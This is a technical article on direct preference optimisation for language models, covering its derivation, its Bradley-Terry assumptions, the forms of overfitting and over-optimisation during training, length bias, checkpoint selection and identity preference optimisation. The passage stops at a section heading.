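# Overfitting in direct preference optimisation and the case for iterative alignment

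## How direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique developers had used to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. A developer collects the comparisons once, then trains the model on them much as one would train a classifier. DPO needs no separate model to score answers, and the model generates no new answers during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for RLHF.

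In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says the method became widely used in late 2023, once people had found data and settings that worked. He lists the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the later models trained with it, though he thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one. A drawback of this economical method is that the comparisons stay fixed after collection while the model trained on them keeps changing.

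### From demonstrations to comparisons

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It does so one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model in this role is called a policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$.

Training on a large amount of text produces a model that continues text fluently but often follows instructions badly. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration supplies one polite reply, while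 a comparison supplies the polite reply and a curt one ("Professors have to deal with it"), with the polite one labelled as preferred. Comparisons are cheaper to gather because choosing between two answers is often easier than writing an expert one.

To learn from such labels, a training method needs some account of how quality produces choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

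$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 0.73, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.95. The formula follows from assuming that the judge perceives each reward with a random error and picks the response that seems better, where the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and DPO depends on this fact.

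### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

RLHF uses the comparisons in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. They then let the policy write responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy towards higher scores, commonly with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation. The objective in this stage is

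$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's: it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself writes. The setting β fixes the price of each unit of movement.

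The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, reliable for text similar to its training data and unreliable elsewhere. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. To study the effects of optimising against such an estimate, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels, then optimised against the second model while tracking the gold score. They found that optimising the second model's score too far can lower the gold score.

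### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and solves it on paper. Since the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, it fits inside the same average as the reward. Dividing by −β then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(x,y)}\right], \qquad w(x,y) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

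If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would be a KL divergence, and the best policy would simply equal the denominator. But its values do not add up to 1. The remedy is to divide them by their total, the normaliser $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$. This adds a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that no choice of policy can alter. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

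$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. A smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, at β = 0.1.

The formula is no use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

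$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The incomputable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the likelihood of the recorded labels. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

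$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The implicit reward of a response, $h_\theta(y)$, is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for it to the reference model's. The margin is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss is ordinary logistic regression with the margin as the predictor, and there is no separate reward model.

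### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, but it assumes conditions that real training only partly meets. The labels must come from a Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify this replacement of pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as one of two approximations behind RLHF, and DPO still relies on it.

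Preferences can easily violate the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng and colleagues imagine three people, each with a consistent ranking of three answers, whose pooled votes prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two to one. No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), one person's preferences can also form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that even preferences without cycles can violate the model. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 88% prefer A to C, but the actual share may be different. A larger network does not help, because the preferences themselves are inconsistent with Bradley-Terry.

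The closed-form optimum also requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a minimal example with three responses and one parameter, in which the policy can make the second-best response more likely only by making the best less likely. When most comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst, DPO makes the second-best more likely, and the policy's average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The example is tiny and the analysis holds for large β, so it shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

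Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the reference model writes both responses in each pair. In their own experiments, however, the summarisation comparisons came from a different but similarly trained model, and the dialogue comparisons came from a model whose identity they did not know. For the dialogue data, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote the data. The reference model must also give every response a probability above zero, or the log-ratios are undefined.

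The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum of the expected loss, which a dataset of a few thousand or even a few million recorded pairs can only approximate. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the responses the policy currently generates. DPO has no such penalty during training, because β only multiplies the log-ratios of responses already in the dataset.

### One comparison, worked through

This example uses a single pair and a β of 0.1, the default in the original paper. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero. The predicted probability that a person prefers the preferred response is therefore 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-ratio of the preferred response to +5 and lowers that of the rejected response to −5, the implicit rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, and the margin becomes 1. The predicted probability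 then rises to σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss falls to −log 0.73, or 0.31.

A log-ratio of +5 means that the preferred response has become about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and a log-ratio of −5 means that the rejected response has become about 148 times less likely. Over a response of a hundred tokens, a 148-fold increase averages only about 5% per token, so training reaches these values easily.

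Now suppose the log-ratios are −5 and −15. The preferred response is 148 times *less* likely than before training, and the rejected one about 3.3 million times less likely. The margin is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it while both probabilities fall, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability must go to other responses, about which this comparison contains no information.

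A positive margin also does not guarantee that the preferred response is more probable than the rejected one. If the reference model made the rejected response $e^{12}$ times as likely as the preferred one, a margin of 1 shifts the odds towards the preferred response by a factor of $e^{10}$, but the rejected response is still about seven times as likely.

The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of each training step, has a plain form:

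$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with a larger weight when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In the worked example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.27. Because all responses share the network's parameters, an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses, so the preferred response can still become less likely overall.

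### Three failures that share a name

Writers on DPO use "overfitting" for three different failures, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

In its oldest sense, overfitting means memorising noisy labels. People often disagree about which answer is better. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare DPO summaries with RLHF summaries, two volunteers gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one of the two summaries came from a much weaker setting. A dataset that records one verdict per pair therefore contains many verdicts that another judge would have reversed. A large network can memorise these individually, but what it learns from them will not carry over to new prompts. The symptom is higher accuracy on the training comparisons than on held-out ones.

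A policy can also lose the pull towards the reference model when every label is correct. Wills and colleagues show that the margin minimising the expected loss equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the better response. If 73 people in 100 prefer it, the ideal margin is about 1, so training has a finite target. If all of them do, the ideal margin is infinite, and no positive value of β keeps the policy close to the reference model. The same is true of a pair with only one recorded label, because its recorded preference is also unanimous.

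In over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues studied in RLHF, the training objective keeps improving while the quality of the output falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and in 2023 its inventors left open whether a slight late dip in their own dialogue results was over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found that quality also rises and then falls in DPO, often before training has gone through the dataset once. Repeated exposure to the same labels cannot explain a decline that begins so early. Over-optimisation describes the decline in quality rather than its cause, and either of the other two failures may contribute to it.

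### Offline, on-policy and iterative training

Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. Whether those comparisons are also on-policy depends on where the responses came from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines data as on-policy if the responses were sampled from the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. A fixed dataset sampled from the reference model is therefore on-policy at the first step of training, when the policy and the reference model are still identical, and drifts off-policy with every later update. Iterative training repeatedly samples responses from the latest policy, labels them and runs preference optimisation on the new pairs. The dataset is still fixed within each round, as in ordinary DPO, so the policy can drift away from it until the next round begins.

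## How output quality rises and then falls during training

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported a late dip in a dialogue model's win rate but did not explain it. The win rate was the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the preferred answer in the dataset. It quickly reached its best level and held fairly steady, then fell slightly. A small dip on a single dataset could not show whether this was over-optimisation, since noise or a quirk in GPT-4's judgements might have caused it.

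A better test needs many training runs that move the policy by different amounts, so that any decline shows up as a pattern across them. Rafailov and colleagues ran that test in 2024.

### Experiments on Reddit summaries

The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. The models came from the open Pythia family and had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then one epoch (a full pass) over the comparisons. The team repeated this for seven values of β and three losses: DPO's own, IPO (which penalises the squared distance from a fixed target margin) and SLiC (which is zero once a pair's margin is large enough). The resulting policies summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset. The team shuffled the order of the two summaries because model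 judges can favour one position.

Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Lowering β improved the summaries at first, but lowering it further made them worse. The same pattern appeared within single runs. At low β, most runs did best after about a quarter of the data, and then the win rate fell while KL divergence kept rising. At 128 comparisons per step, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, so the best checkpoint came soon after the learning rate finished its 150-step warmup. The team saved only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so the true peak could have come somewhat earlier or later.

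The smallest model (1B) performed worst. Under the same settings as the larger models, it moved much further from its reference model and showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once. The 6.9B model was more resistant, and showed little or no decline under the IPO loss. IPO produced lower KL divergences than DPO at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from moving the policy less.

The effect of size in DPO can be reconciled with earlier work on RLHF. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy over-optimised about as much as a smaller one, whereas a larger reward model held up better. A DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so enlarging the policy enlarges the reward model too.

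### The over-optimisation curve

The 2024 team borrowed a formula for the hump from Gao and colleagues, who had fitted it to the gold scores of policies trained by reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in quality over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The formula uses a square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so moving twice as far roughly quadruples it. The constant $a$ sets how much quality improves over the first stretch of movement, and $b$ sets how fast further gains shrink. Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mostly to the reward model's errors on text unlike its training data. They found the formula by trying several forms, without deriving it from theory, and they warn that it probably fails close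 to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative for positive $b$, so this is a maximum. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance at which it peaks.

In an invented case with $a = 10$ and $b = 5$, quality peaks at $d^* = e^{1} \approx 2.72$, where the KL divergence is 7.4 and the win rate has risen by 13.6 percentage points.

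| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 13.1 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.2 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | −3.2 |

Most of the gain comes early, and the curve is flat near its peak. Doubling the KL divergence from its value at the peak loses only about a point, which is too little to detect in a test on 256 prompts. The peak's position is also very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 5 to 4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to about 20 and the gain from 13.6 to 17.9 points. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $b$ with nearly the same $a$.

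For the Pythia runs, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates instead of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$. Gao and colleagues had used the latter form, $d(a - bd)$, for a different method, picking the best of several sampled answers. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they do not show that the curve needs a logarithm. The choice of curve affects extrapolation, because the quadratic in $d$ loses all its gain at twice the peak distance and the logarithmic curve at 2.7 times.

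Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate what fresh labels would add in RLHF. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, training a new reward model before each, and suppose that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up. Each round then gains $R(d/k)$, and the total is

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

In the invented example, the formula predicts that reaching $d = 2.72$ in two rounds instead of one would add $5 \times 2.72 \times \log 2$, or about 9.4 points. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail once the rounds became too short.

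### Longer answers and the length penalty

Answers get longer during DPO training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using the 2.8B Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Preferred answers in these datasets are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet the DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the range of the data, and smaller values of β made them even longer.

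To find out why, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward each policy had learned. This reward had little or no relation to length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on answers the policy itself had written. The training data could not correct this bias because its comparisons did not cover the text where the bias appeared. The implicit reward can therefore fail on new text much as a separate reward model does. This counts against the view in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) that DPO merely overfits its training set and escapes reward over-optimisation because it uses no reward model.

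Their remedy is to charge the policy for each token. They subtract $\lambda |y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the length of the response, and repeat the DPO derivation. The loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

If $\lambda = 0.01$ and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the added term is 1. The pair then counts as partly learned before training begins, and its weight in the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so training gives more weight to pairs in which people chose the shorter response. Policies trained with this penalty produced responses of about the same average length as policies trained with a much larger β, but their win rates were close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. *Length Desensitization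 in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another correction, which cut output length by 10 to 40% and raised scores.

Length also bears on the question from 2023. Park and colleagues repeated the dialogue experiment with the same data and model size. Within the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO was producing answers almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its win rate peaked at that point, and afterwards only length and KL divergence grew. The run with a length penalty improved steadily for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO first exploits the judge's bias towards long answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

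In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, the judge, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when it was told only to pick the better summary. In one comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over RLHF's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time with this simple prompt, and 54% of the time when it was also told to consider conciseness.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty to the 2.8B model on the summarisation task, the win rate at each KL divergence changed, but it still rose and then fell as the divergence grew. They thought the penalty might even make this worse. The two findings are compatible, because Park and colleagues followed one value of β on dialogue, and their penalised run may not have moved far enough from the reference model for quality to fall. Rafailov and colleagues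 covered a wide range of KL divergences. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and at tight KL settings. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature available.

The late dip of 2023 therefore fits a pattern that later work established, and the judge's taste for length probably shaped that particular curve.

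### Measurements on newer models

The 2024 experiments used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and mostly one task, though Gemma2-2b, a newer but smaller model, produced similar curves on the dialogue data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a pool of language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 scored them. After every epoch they compared the policy with the model it started from on 805 varied prompts, using Llama-3-70B as judge. On all four models, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

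Quality began to fall much later here than in the Pythia runs, where the fall began within the first epoch. Several differences could explain this. Barla and colleagues froze each model and trained small added matrices, about 0.5 to 1.5% of its parameters, whereas the Pythia runs updated all the parameters. They also used different data, a different judge and a different learning rate, and ran only one random seed. Because the timing varies between setups, a quarter of an epoch is not a general stopping point.

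The same rise and fall occurs outside ordinary chat training. *POET* (2025) studies models that rewrite prompts for image generators. Their win rates improved until DPO had used all 60,000 training examples about once. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined while the match between image and text kept improving, a trade-off that was not visible in the average. *POET* suggests that more data would help where more passes over the same data would not. Gao and colleagues had found the same with reward models. Four epochs gave no better gold score than one, but one epoch on four times as much data gave a higher score.

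*RePO* (2025) offers weaker support. It tests a DPO variant that filters comparisons by their margin. On Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, output quality rises and then falls as the filter gets stricter. The formula from RLHF also fits these results, with the average margin in place of $d$. But the results compare filter settings, so poor quality at one end may reflect too little learning rather than overfitting.

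How far a policy can usefully move from the reference model depends heavily on the quality of the labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) compares DPO on unreliable labels, accurate labels and an even mixture of the two. With accurate labels, policies that moved further from the reference model tended to gain more. As the labels got worse, small values of β did more damage, and only a suitably large β gave any improvement, though it also held back useful learning.

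Why does β lose its hold at loose settings? Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, give an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Write $\rho$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, so that the margin is $\beta\rho$. Near the start of training, where $\rho$ is close to zero, the DPO loss on one pair is approximately

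$$\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2\rho^2$$

The middle term rewards widening the gap and the last term resists it. If the current policy had written both responses, the last term would, on average, pull in the same direction as a true KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, this holds only while the policy is close to the model that wrote the responses, so the restraint becomes less reliable as the policy moves away. In an example with four possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that the last term's direction diverged quickly from that of the KL penalty as β became small, and could even oppose it.

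DPO can still finish well ahead of its starting point. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that went through two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning. The loss fell and the margin grew, and the final checkpoint still scored higher than the starting model on every group of held-out tasks, whether the evaluation took one sampled answer or the best of several. Because this comparison covers only the starting model and the final checkpoint, it does not show whether an intermediate checkpoint was better still.

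### Choosing when to stop

The usual defence against overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples, but this works badly for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the held-out loss and with implicit-reward accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher implicit reward. Under DPO and SLiC, accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. Under IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation vanished among checkpoints of the same model size. The held-out loss was no better than accuracy at predicting the win rate.

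Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint, and that higher losses went with better win rates. This mismatch makes sense because the loss evaluates existing responses from another source, while the win rate evaluates the responses the policy currently generates.

Developers have looked for a better signal among the metrics they already record during training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents that call software tools. One improved the agent in airline, retail and banking tasks, while another overfitted and its banking score fell to 0.01. A positive implicit reward for the preferred response was a better sign of a good checkpoint than the margin or accuracy. This is unlikely to be a general rule, because win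 rates in the Pythia experiments at first rose as that reward fell.

The dependable way to choose a checkpoint is to sample answers from several and judge them. Generating and judging answers for an 8B model took Barla and colleagues about 30 minutes on one GPU, against 3.6 hours to train for an epoch, so monitoring win rates during training seems feasible, although they call it impossible. Measuring win rates precisely is harder. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the highest of several close scores is partly due to luck. A judge that favours long answers will also favour checkpoints that produce them, so choosing a checkpoint also requires checking answer length and, ideally, collecting some human judgements.

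Tuning β is the other way to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. In RLHF, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

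## Why the loss keeps widening gaps it has already learned

Tuning β can help only if β affects the policy that training is moving towards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that when every recorded comparison between two responses has the same winner, which is very common, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

### Unanimous preferences

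If people always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy's odds of $y'$ against $y$ are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$. When the gap is infinite, this multiplier is zero for any finite $\beta$, so the optimal policy gives $y'$ zero probability.

The weight on a pair's gradient is 1 − σ(margin), which shrinks as the margin grows but stays above zero, so training keeps pushing the margin wider.

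| Margin | Loss on the pair | Gradient weight | Change in the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | $e^{10}$, about 22,000 times |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | $e^{30}$, about $10^{13}$ times |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times |

At a margin of 3, the policy already gives the recorded choice a probability of 95%, and further training can lower the pair's loss by at most 0.049. Training still widens the gap, because the loss on a pair with one label has no term that penalises a wider gap. Raising the margin from 3 to 5 multiplies the odds by a further factor of about 500 million.

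The shrinking weight slows the margin's growth. If a pair had its own parameters and training used plain gradient descent, moving the margin from 3 to 5 would take about 48 times as many steps as moving it from 0 to 1. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which can cancel part of this slowdown.

Unanimous records are common, even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time, for which the correct margin is log 4, or 1.39. With only one label, the ideal margin is instead infinite, and one time in five it favours the worse response. Extra labels help only slowly, because five judges would still all choose the better response about a third of the time, and ten judges about a tenth of the time.

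*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) extends the result. When each pair has one label, as in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the best achievable loss does not depend on the reference model at any β, even in variants of DPO that replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance. If the recorded preferences lie strictly between 0 and 1, β again controls how closely the policy follows the reference model. A very large β returns the policy to the reference model, and a β close to zero puts all the probability on the single best response.

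Even with unlimited accurate labels, common settings of β let the policy move very far from the reference model. With β = 0.1 and the correct margin of 1.39, the optimal policy changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million.

### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced this problem to the log-odds. In their general objective, the policy maximises the average of an increasing function Ψ of the preference probability, minus a KL penalty. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, choosing $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This Ψ grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising $q$ from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it by 0.70, compared with only 0.41 for raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6.

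Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. The reward of a response is then its win rate, $p(y \succ \mu)$, against responses from μ, the distribution that supplied the dataset. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the reward gap is always finite. The optimal policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO. With τ in the role of β, and $\rho$ again for the difference between two log-ratios, it satisfies

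$$\rho(y, y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

These win rates are unknown, so the training loss can use only the recorded labels. Let $I$ be 1 if $y$ beat $y'$ and 0 if it lost. The team proved that minimising the average of $(\rho - I/\tau)^2$ gives the same policy as fitting the true difference in win rates. The proof works because $\rho$ splits into one term for each response and both responses are drawn independently from μ. Averaging over opponents then turns the individual labels into win rates.

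Each recorded comparison enters this loss twice. In the order preferred-rejected its label is 1, and in the reverse order its label is 0. Averaging the two gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\rho - \tfrac{1}{\tau})^2 + \rho^2\Big] = \Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The IPO loss is therefore the squared distance between $\rho$ and a target of $1/(2\tau)$. Training widens the gap until $\rho$ reaches the target and narrows it if $\rho$ goes past. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, a 148-fold change in the odds. DPO at β = 0.1 reaches the same gap at a margin of only 0.5 and keeps widening it.

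The finite target also limits the damage from a mislabelled record. If 80% of labels favour one response and 20% the other, the opposing targets average $0.3/\tau$, which is 3 at τ = 0.1, whereas a single label gives a target of 5. In DPO at β = 0.1, the correct $\rho$ for the same split is 13.9, but the optimal $\rho$ for a single label is infinite.

Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and $y_1$ always beats $y_2$. When $y_1$ is compared with a response drawn at random from the reference model, half the time that response is $y_2$ and $y_1$ wins. The other half it is $y_1$ itself, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The win rate is then 3/4 for $y_1$ and 1/4 for $y_2$. IPO gives $y_1$ a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 at both values of τ.

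### Tests with three and four responses

To check that training reaches these solutions, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues fitted very small policies with one adjustable number per response. The first dataset had three responses and three comparisons, in which $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $a$ beat $c$. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing $a$, however large τ was, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

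The three responses in this dataset have win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so the exact IPO solution puts neighbouring responses $1/(3\tau)$ apart in log-probability relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives all three equal probability, the policy's probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

If the last comparison were reversed, so that $c$ beat $a$, the three wins would form a cycle and the optimal DPO policy would equal the reference model. In general, the DPO optimum for a table of responses is finite only if every response beats every other, either directly or through a chain of recorded wins. A dataset with two responses and one label per prompt never meets this condition.

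A response's probability can also fall to zero if the response never wins a comparison. The team considers this less disruptive than a single response taking all the probability, but much more common. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses appear only once, and losing that one comparison is enough. One defeat is weak evidence about a response's quality, so a cautious method would stay close to the reference model in such cases.

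Their last example has four responses and known preference probabilities. The first response beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The team reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first, and attributes DPO's choice to the lopsided 99% preference. The printed probabilities do not support this result. When both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, the exact DPO solution orders implicit rewards by win rate, just as IPO does. With uniform sampling, the fourth response has a win rate of 0.69 and the first only 0.50, so both methods should rank the fourth highest, though they differ in how far they separate the responses. A misprint or uneven sampling might explain the reported result.

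### From a table of probabilities to a trained network

The argument so far concerns the exact minimum of the loss for a policy that can set every probability separately. Real training differs from this in two ways, and both weaken the argument.

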